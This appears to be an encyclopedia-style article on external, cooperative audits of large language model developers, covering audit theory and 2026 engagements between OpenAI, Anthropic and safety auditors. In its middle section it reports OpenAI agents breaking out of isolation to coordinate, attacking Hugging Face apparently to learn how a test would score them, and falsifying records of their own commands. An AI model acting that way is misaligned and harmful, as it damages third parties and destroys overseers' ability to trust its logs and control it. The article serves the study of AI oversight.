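# External, cooperative audits of large language models: process audits and technology audits

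## What it means to audit a language model

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. An audit of a large language model is an independent examination of the model, the company that developed it, or both. The auditor gathers evidence, weighs it against a standard or a list of risks, and reports the result to people who need to rely on it, such as customers, regulators, investors or the company's own board. In an external, cooperative audit, the auditor comes from outside the company, and the company gives the auditor access to systems, records or staff that the public cannot reach.

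Auditing is much older than language models. The word comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and Romans used it for official examinations of spoken accounts. Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required directors to give investors audited financial statements. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, also describes two other histories. Safety auditors check whether a business follows its own policies and the law. Social scientists use "audit study" for a kind of field experiment. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed mainly in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. AI auditors have borrowed from all three traditions and inherited a disagreement about the company's role, since an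 accountant needs access to the company's books but the résumé experiment would have failed if the employers had known about it.

### Audits, evaluations, red-teaming and certification

Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that the terms "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" are losing their meaning because so many people treat them as synonyms.

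*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or system, or of the organisation that operates it. Verification is confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give other people assurance (justified confidence) that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. An audit will therefore usually include evaluations. For example, a developer that scores its own model on a test of chemistry knowledge has evaluated the model. An auditor would also want to know whether that was the right test, whether the company ran it on the version it released, and whether it left any bad results out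 of its report.

Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to expose a model's weaknesses or make it produce harmful outputs. Bogen points out that companies use it for two different purposes. To discover unforeseen harms, a company should recruit a broad group of testers who are free to use the system in realistic ways. To check a particular safeguard, it will probably do better with specialists in the dangerous subject who follow a fixed protocol. An auditor can use the results of both, but cannot learn from a list of successful attacks alone how much of the system the testers covered or what the company did about their findings.

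A certificate states that a product or company meets a fixed standard, so certification requires an existing standard and an institution that protects the integrity of the process. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but an auditor can also report without issuing one. Proposals differ somewhat on how definite the report must be. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an effective external audit must end in an outcome, such as pass or fail, because the people who rely on it need something to act on. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to attach a level of assurance to each conclusion and list the conditions under which it holds. How definite a report can be depends largely on whether there is a standard to pass, and language models have often lacked one.

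### One model, many products

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, until it is good at predicting how passages in a huge collection of text continue. In the second, fine-tuning, they adapt the model with a much smaller set of examples. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers, the developers use the ratings to estimate which answers people prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to give such answers.

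Then the developer releases the model, through an interface that other companies' software can call or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Many other companies add their own instructions, data and sometimes further fine-tuning, and sell the result as a tutor, a coding assistant or a tool for doctors.

Unlike a language model, the system that Wilson et al. (2021) audited had a single purpose. It was software from pymetrics, a company that used games to help screen job candidates for employers. There was also a legal benchmark for it, the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, under which the selection rate for any racial, ethnic or gender group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. The auditors could reduce their work to five questions about whether the system was as fair as pymetrics promised, and answer them from source code and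 data.

A general-purpose model cannot be audited as compactly as the pymetrics system. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) gives several reasons. The possible outputs are nearly limitless, so nobody can check them all in advance. Whether an output does harm often depends on where someone uses it, which an auditor examining the model alone does not see. When harm occurs, it may be unclear whether the developer or the company that adapted the model is at fault. The pymetrics auditors learned a good deal from reading the source code, but this helps much less with a general-purpose model because most of what matters is in the weights, which no engineer wrote line by line. People also disagree about what counts as fair, truthful or toxic, and the answer can change between countries and settings.

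Auditing only the finished products would miss risks that arise earlier, such as those from the way a developer collected its training data. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model. Conversely, an auditor who has examined only the model can say little about unlawful discrimination in hiring, for example, because the law differs by jurisdiction and the facts depend on the product.

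### The distinctions auditors use

An internal auditor works for the company and usually reports to its board. Internal auditors can see almost everything, but they may grow too close to colleagues, and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business. An external auditor is an independent third party, who generally sees less but whom outsiders have more reason to believe. In practice, independence comes in degrees. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sets out a scale. At the bottom, a team reviews its own work. Next come reviews by colleagues who answer to the same managers, and then by an outside firm that the audited company pays. At the top is an auditor whom another party appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. According to the paper, the audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms today.

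External auditors may work with or without the company's help. Adversarial audits, done without that help, descend from the social scientists' experiments. The academic field of AI auditing largely grew out of a 2014 article in this tradition, *Auditing Algorithms* by Sandvig and colleagues. Adversarial audits usually aim to expose harm. In 2018, for example, Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the companies soon improved their products. Cooperative audits, which some authors call collaborative, aim mainly to provide assurance, but also to improve the system.

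Some writers would not call adversarial work an "audit", though the name matters less than the difference in what adversarial and cooperative work can find out. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires auditors to have formal access to the system. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note that investigations by journalists, academics and non-profit groups do not conventionally count as audits, although they credit these outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias.

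Audits can also be divided into compliance audits and risk audits. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares the company or system with existing rules, such as the four-fifths rule. In a risk audit, the auditor has no complete set of rules and examines how the company or system works to find out what could go wrong. Financial auditors added risk audits to compliance audits in the 1980s, when clients began to expect advice on business risks as well as a check on past transactions.

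The most consequential distinction is between process audits and technology audits. Mökander's review starts from two ways researchers had used the word "auditing", which it labels technology-oriented and process-oriented. Technology-oriented auditing, the narrower conception, means feeding a system many inputs, recording the outputs and inferring how the system behaves. Ulloa and colleagues did this in 2019 with software agents that imitated people using search engines, a setup that can run for a long time and flag unequal treatment. Process-oriented auditing, the broader conception, means examining how an organisation trains its staff, assembles its data, tests a system before release and monitors it afterwards.

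An outsider can often carry out a technology audit without anyone's permission. A process audit normally needs permission, but it can reveal why a system behaves as it does. If a hiring system favours men, for example, tests of its inputs and outputs will show this, while the company's records may show that the training data contained few women, or that nobody checked for the problem before release.

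Mökander found that the two groups of researchers seldom engaged with each other's work, and argued that their approaches could be combined, with tests of inputs and outputs forming part of a wider examination of the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company's risk from one component tested in isolation. A model might do well on every test while the company protects its weights badly, or while staff use a more dangerous model that the public never sees. This is a good argument for examining both the model and the company, but it isn't evidence that doing so works. Mökander acknowledged that in 2023 claims about both the benefits and the limits of AI auditing lacked empirical support.

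Audits also differ in timing. Before release, an auditor can catch problems early and warn other companies about uses for which the model is unfit, but has to guess what people will do with it. After release, the auditor has evidence from real use, but some of the harm may already have happened. Audits after release can be snapshots, done once or at intervals, or continuous, usually with software that checks the system's behaviour automatically. Most AI audits have been snapshots. Brundage and colleagues think a snapshot of a language model can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer adjusts the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. They want every finding to state its conditions explicitly and to lapse automatically when one of them stops holding.

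### The seven claims of 2023

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, applied these distinctions to language models and concluded that audits should be external yet collaborative. They drew on three older traditions. IT auditors examine a provider's software development and quality management. Computer scientists test and verify software, including models. Product certifiers test consumer goods for legal compliance and safety before they reach the market. The paper combines these traditions in a three-layer scheme in which auditors examine the company, the model before its release, and the products that others build on it.

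The scheme rests on seven claims about what would make an audit of a language model feasible and effective:

1. *Checking compliance alone is unlikely to give adequate assurance.* Standards and regulations for language models had yet to emerge, and rules for one sector do not fit a model that people can adapt to almost any sector.
2. *The audits must be external.* Internal auditors may collude with the people they examine, and a company under strong competitive pressure may ignore their advice.
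3. *Developers and auditors must actively collaborate.* Evaluating a language model takes access, resources and technical knowledge that the developer is best placed to provide.
4. *Auditors need to examine both the organisation and the technology.* Some risks show up in the finished application, while others, such as those in the sourcing of training data, are easier to deal with at the developer.
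5. *Technology audits need significant changes in method.* Auditors designed the existing methods for systems with a specific function in a well-defined setting, such as analysing images in radiology.
6. *Audits of the model itself will play a key role.* The developer knows little about how others will use the model, so somebody has to establish its limits and tell them.
7. *Some monitoring must continue after release.* Models can show abilities that nobody anticipated, and some can go on learning from new data, so testing at one moment misses things.

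The first half of the case for claim 1 describes conditions in 2023, and it weakens with every law or standard that gives auditors a rule to check. The second half, about adaptability, does not depend on the date. In claim 7, the point about learning does not apply to a model whose weights stay fixed between updates. The claim still holds, because the changes that Brundage and colleagues describe are enough to make an old result unreliable.

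### What cooperation costs

Claims 2 and 3 are in tension, because one requires auditors to keep their distance from the company and the other requires them to work closely with it. Mökander and colleagues accept both, arguing that outside auditors should verify what the developer says and also help it find risks and shape its future models. They concede that people may reasonably question how independent such an auditor is, and they leave open who should do the audits.

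The idea that an audit can be both external and cooperative comes from financial auditing. Mökander's review credits it to Michael Power's 1997 book *The Audit Society*, in which Power observed that auditing presupposes independence yet works best when auditor and company cooperate towards a common goal. The book also describes financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort, so it is an ambiguous endorsement of the practice. AI auditors also have a different bargaining position from financial auditors. A company that must publish audited accounts has to open its books to an auditor, but where no law requires an audit, an AI developer can refuse one, as the policy researcher Alex Engler argued in 2021, and can therefore set terms.

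Raji and colleagues define external oversight as the work of people with no employment or contract with the audited company. Under that definition, an external, cooperative audit barely exists, because cooperation of any depth requires at least a confidentiality agreement. This seems too strict to be useful, since a university team that signed such an agreement would fall into the same category as the company's own staff. They make a stronger point when they say that an audit may work no differently from a company auditing itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and little happens afterwards. They also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before, though they note that auditors who stay longer learn more about the firm.

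Bogen separates three things a company might control in an audit: which systems the auditor examines, what the auditor may ask, and what the public learns. In the pymetrics audit, which the auditors called a "cooperative audit", the company's control varied across these. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), company employees introduced the auditors to the system and helped them with the code. Pymetrics also gave them documentation, source code and representative datasets without learning in advance which tests they had planned, according to the auditors' page, *Algorithm Audits*. The page includes the agreements both sides signed beforehand and a lightly redacted report. To keep the company at arm's length, the auditors structured the work as a grant to Northeastern University, according to the *pymetrics audit result whitepaper*.

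The auditors kept control of their methods, and much of the paperwork is open to inspection. But all five of their questions concerned guarantees that pymetrics already claimed to offer. Raji and colleagues object that the company helped to frame the questions, which they think compromised the auditors' independence. The auditors found that the service "did faithfully implement the stated fairness guarantees", which an outsider could hardly have established without the source code. They did not examine whether the games measured anyone's ability to do a job.

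## The terms between the auditor and the company

The pymetrics auditors published the agreements they had signed, but an auditor of a language model may not be free to do that. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers, and one clause makes the contract terms confidential.

The extracts show the terms from which auditors have had to negotiate. A tester may publish its work for non-commercial purposes if the text reveals no confidential information and OpenAI approves it in writing beforehand. Confidential information includes anything the tester learned by using a model that is still unreleased when the tester wants to publish. For example, if a tester discovers that an unreleased model is good at designing cyberattacks, it can ask OpenAI to approve a report once the model is public.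 If OpenAI keeps the model for its own staff, the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI allows its publication. Under another extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

A company has sensible reasons to want some control over an auditor's report. Test results can reveal how it trained a model, and mistakes in a report can unfairly damage the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for severe risks, considers it very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosures. But a right to approve the text goes much further than that, and much of the bargaining since 2025 has been about narrowing this right.

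### The main engagements

METR worked under OpenAI's approval rule at least twice, for its October 2025 review of the safety experiments behind the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the two, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The companies decided which of their non-public information that report could include, but they had no right to approve the report itself.

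In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, models that act over many steps without a person directing each one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages during a test of hacking skills, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI let the three researchers investigate on its premises. In roughly the same weeks, METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes this pilot.

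In September, Anthropic said it would admit embedded auditors, who work inside a company for weeks or months, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent auditors "employee-like access". Reuters reported that Anthropic's first embedded auditor would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of their agreements. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of the other two.

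| Engagement | What the auditor examines | The company's power over publication | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, METR, October 2025 | OpenAI's methods for one set of experiments | Approval of the text | Only advice OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days |
| Frontier Risk Report, METR, May 2026 | Internal models and private information at four companies | Approval of non-public facts only | Any company could leave without the public knowing |
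| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, June 2026 | The model, its written reasoning and some answers from OpenAI | Approval of the text | An informal understanding that the review covered confidentiality only |
| Monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood, July–August 2026 (CNA) | Internal code and documents, with access to some staff | Redaction of a public summary | No independent right to disclose redactions |
| Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues, August 2026 | Seven questions about one incident | Redaction of any non-public information | A statement on whether important redactions remain undescribed |
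| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whether models work covertly against their developer | Redaction of confidential information | OpenAI must attest to what its staff say before Apollo can publish it |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 (thezvi) | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI says auditors may publish their findings | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
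| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redaction, and no results on internal-only models | A public record of access requests and refusals |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 (thezvi) | Model internals during training | Goodfire will publish some findings | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Faculty at Anthropic (Reuters) | Still open in October 2026 | Still open in October 2026 | Anthropic reserves approval rights over new firms' reports |

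### Scope, access and methods

OpenAI limited METR's gpt-oss review to suggesting improvements to its fine-tuning experiments, which tested whether someone with bad intentions could make the models dangerous. A suggestion counted only if it bore on catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also invited advice on safeguards. METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR did not examine the model's abilities as a whole or ask whether OpenAI should release the weights.

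A developer about to release a model can fairly ask for advice in time to act on it. But readers may mistake a review of one experiment for a verdict on the release, so the report has to state its scope, as METR's did near the top.

In that review, METR commented on methods that OpenAI had chosen. Under the November agreement with METR, as thezvi quotes it, the two sides fix the training run and the access in advance, and METR then decides what to look for and which experiments to try next. This seems workable because OpenAI knows which systems and records it will have to open, and METR can follow up a surprise without renegotiating. But the agreement doesn't help METR with surprises outside the chosen run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misbehaviour.

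Access raises a harder problem, because an auditor may need information that the developer considers among its most valuable secrets, such as how it rewards a model during training, to judge the risk. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information on three grounds: technical infeasibility, security risks and intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also agreed not to hide data merely because the data might look bad. An outsider could rarely prove that OpenAI had broken that promise, since nearly any document about training touches on intellectual property.

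Transluce negotiated a clause that depends less on good faith. Its staff can ask for more access at any point during their six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face investigation as an audit

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is a Redwood employee who was working on contract for METR. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit at the end of July. The researchers had questions about how OpenAI had assembled their data, so it invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. They spent six days on the premises in total. The formal scope did not entitle them to the later visits, which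 they got by documenting what was missing.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the auditor. These included the order of events, how the agents worked together, why they joined an attack they recognised was outside their task, and how they tampered with records of their own actions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The resulting report describes in detail what the agents did, but does not assess whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner or whether the fixes will work.

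The evidence consisted mainly of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the report describes as often unreliable. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

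The records, which OpenAI supplied, missed a small part of the activity. Some of the agents under investigation had also found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. A financial auditor given a forged invoice can usually check it with a bank or supplier. These researchers could run experiments on the models, but they had no independent records to check against.

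According to The Decoder, METR has since said that for a thorough investigation of this kind, investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also accepts that a narrower first investigation can get basic facts to the public sooner, as the August report did.

### Staff on both sides

Developers fear that an auditor's employee will learn something inside one company and take it to a rival. Reuters reported that measures under discussion in October included having company staff observe embedded teams and barring an auditor embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure could weaken auditing, because few people are qualified and auditors learn what good practice looks like partly by comparing companies. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI had the researchers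 accompanied on site and supplied the laptops or other devices, which never left the building. Those precautions address the same fear and leave the auditor free to work elsewhere afterwards.

OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Because the terms name these grounds, Transluce could contest a refusal based on something else, such as a researcher's past criticism of the company. Transluce would take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though it can also go to the committee directly.

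The rules about whom an auditor may talk to have caused more trouble. OpenAI chooses which employees can speak to Apollo about confidential matters, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the auditors, the auditors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the reporters that interviews matter because employees point out what an auditor has missed. The rule seems likely to deter the most useful witnesses, employees with concerns they do not want managers to know about.

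A company could reasonably object that employees misremember things, or speak confidently about projects they know only from the outside. To address this, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally states that the information is correct, which is called attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

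This arrangement is better for readers than a simple ban. An attested fact is also stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, because the company has put its name to it. But when OpenAI declines to attest, readers learn that something is missing without learning what it is, or whether it was false or just awkward for the company. Apollo's other option, finding independent proof, depends on its access to documents and data.

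### Payment

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its assessments of AI companies, though it accepts free access and tokens, the units by which developers charge for model use. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers used an estimated $400,000 in credits from OpenAI for six days on site and the related analysis, an amount few non-profits could have afforded. Transluce also takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing, devices and workspace.

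OpenAI offers all its outside testers compensation and promises that payment won't depend on the results, but a tester might still soften a report in the hope of a second contract. Testers can also face pressure that doesn't involve money. METR, for example, depends on companies for access whether or not they pay it.

Goodfire's engagement is the furthest from an ordinary audit. Its main task is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but people who call it an independent assessment are asking the public to rely on it for something it is not mainly designed to provide.

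### Errors, edits and redactions

An auditor should want the company to see a draft, because outsiders get things wrong. The Hugging Face researchers at first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, meant a stage in a large project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. If they had published after the second visit, without giving anyone a chance to correct them, their account of who organised the agents would have been missing a central part.

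Company comments become a problem when they go beyond facts. In addition to its redactions, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face researchers feedback on their draft, and they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone as well as making corrections. Wijk and colleagues disclosed this, and say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, which affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Their argument has some force, since the public would have had only OpenAI's version if the company had refused to admit them, but readers cannot know what the report's original tone was.

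METR's arrangement for the Frontier Risk Report was tighter. It sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. A similar clause, with a fixed review period and the auditor deciding what to change, would let the company catch mistakes while the auditor decides what the report emphasizes.

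Redaction needs a different rule, because here the company has a legitimate veto. Engagements differ widely in how much the auditor may disclose about the use of that veto. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page internal report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they said they expected more openness in future. Under its later agreement, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove something simply because it is unfavourable.

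The Hugging Face report falls between these. In a redaction summary statement on the front page, the researchers say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the researchers describe the gap, the statement would have had to reflect that, which gives the company a reason to agree on a description. Some of the gaps are easy to see. OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

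Such a statement depends on what the auditor considers important. METR made the same kind of statement in the Frontier Risk Report, and admitted that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims but that it did not consider important enough to mention. METR also says that it set a fairly high bar for resisting redactions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. Leaving out a weak claim is good practice, but this admission is more troubling alongside the others, because readers cannot tell which claims METR dropped because they were weak and which it dropped for the sake of the relationship.

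One of METR's six most urgent recommendations in its gpt-oss review was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as highly dangerous. METR judged that OpenAI had only partly addressed it. METR's discussion of OpenAI's response originally cited differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, but OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference, saying that drafts are confidential. METR kept its conclusion and disclosed the edit, but readers lost some of the evidence on the point where METR was least satisfied.

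Transluce accepted a much larger restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish anything about that model. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will read them. The published findings will therefore leave out the models that the public knows least about. OpenAI can be more flexible, since the Hugging Face report discusses a "highly-persistent internal model" that took part in the experiments.

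### Approval and exit

METR begins its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by warning that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR writes that both sides informally understood that the team would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone, and that METR made no changes it considered problematic. METR could publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

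An understanding like this works only until the findings are serious. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have used its contractual right if METR had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release. The contract would still have applied even if OpenAI had abandoned the understanding. The Frontier Risk Report avoided this problem by limiting the companies' approval to non-public information about themselves.

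METR let any company leave the exercise silently at any time before the company approved the release of non-public information. Companies might fear signing up to an assessment with no template, so this clause probably helped to bring in four of the largest developers. It also means that the published list of participants includes only companies that were content to stay. If another developer had joined, seen its private report and withdrawn, the public would have no way of finding out.

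Announcing the participants at the start would be a simple change that would help. OpenAI did this in November when it named its four auditors. If one of those engagements ends early or produces no report, people will at least know to ask why.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside auditors should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded auditors could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some auditors seemed to have progressed.

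Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that auditors it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models work and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that auditors could disclose whether there had been major redactions.

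Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story. Under its policy, an auditor earns editorial independence over time, but outsiders most need to know that a report is the auditor's own when the firm is new. A new firm is also more likely to misread what it finds, but giving the company a right to comment would solve that problem. If Faculty counts as a new firm, its reports would need Anthropic's approval. OpenAI's description fits the Hugging Face report reasonably well, but it does not fit the GPT-5.6 Sol report of June, which needed approval, or the monitoring pilot, in which the auditors could not disclose redactions on their own. OpenAI may have been describing a practice it had only recently adopted.

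In September, auditors tried to settle the terms collectively by publishing a letter of minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The conditions include independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, but developers don't have to accept them. Leading AI executives signed a White House accord that month that calls for independent evaluation but leaves the terms open. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that auditors know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

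### What "employee-like" access came to mean

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in late September that auditors need access equivalent to an employee's. Outside auditors had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. Tests of the model alone also miss risks in the company's internal use and procedures. In October, METR called more narrowly for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

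In a November announcement, OpenAI promised auditors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with researchers, and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training). Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, called the access "deep". Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

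Von Arx objected that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where much of the daily conversation takes place. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, complained that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the auditors could investigate and gave each of them different terms. thezvi welcomed the agreements as a start and approved of the choice of auditors, but pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

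OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded audits exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said auditors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they hear informally. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, which is what the critics object to.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, who had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. The stated reason for their dismissal, in thezvi's summary, was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. The three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors bargain with OpenAI over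 small improvements in access during his final week at the company. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

Both accounts can be true, since a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and still give auditors less than it promised. Whatever the merits of each case, the dismissals matter to the audits because the OpenAI staff whom Apollo will interview now know that sharing too much with outside safety researchers can get them fired.

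The comparison with an employee is also a little misleading. An OpenAI researcher can read Slack and talk to anyone in the building but, unlike the auditors, has no right to publish a critical report. Auditors who had to choose between that access and the right to publish would do better to keep the right to publish. A more useful test is whether the auditors have enough access to assess the particular claims they agreed to examine.

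By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the audit's scope. Six Apollo researchers are to spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI thought the scope covered only part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If that is right, the claim about internal use would be very hard to assess, because it concerns what many models did after training.

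Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said the auditors have its largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke was publicly trying to influence decisions while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo and predicted that it would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Neither company has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the two disagree about the scope of the contract or about how quickly OpenAI should widen it.

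Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It calls this practice "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot. The clause allows Apollo to tell readers what it asked to see, even in a report that reaches no conclusion.

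## Process audits: examining how the company works

When OpenAI named its four outside auditors in November 2026, a critic pointed out that none of them would check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Checking that requires a process audit, in which the auditor studies the people, rules and records behind a model.

Mökander and colleagues say that an auditor of a language-model developer should do at least three things. The auditor should review the company's governance structures, including whether its quality checks would catch risks specific to language models. The auditor should also create an audit trail, a chronological record of the model's development that covers its intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests. Finally, the auditor should map responsibilities, so that when something goes wrong it is clear whose job it was to prevent it.

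They argue for mapping responsibilities by citing the 2018 study of software that classified faces by gender. They take the companies' quick improvements as a sign of poor risk management more than of technical limits. If the problem could be fixed that quickly, someone could probably have found it before release if that had been part of their job.

### Choosing the criteria

An auditor first has to decide which standards to judge the company against. Brundage and colleagues recommend the company's own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. They also want auditors to define their own measures, because an auditor who only checks the measures a company picked may miss what it preferred not to measure.

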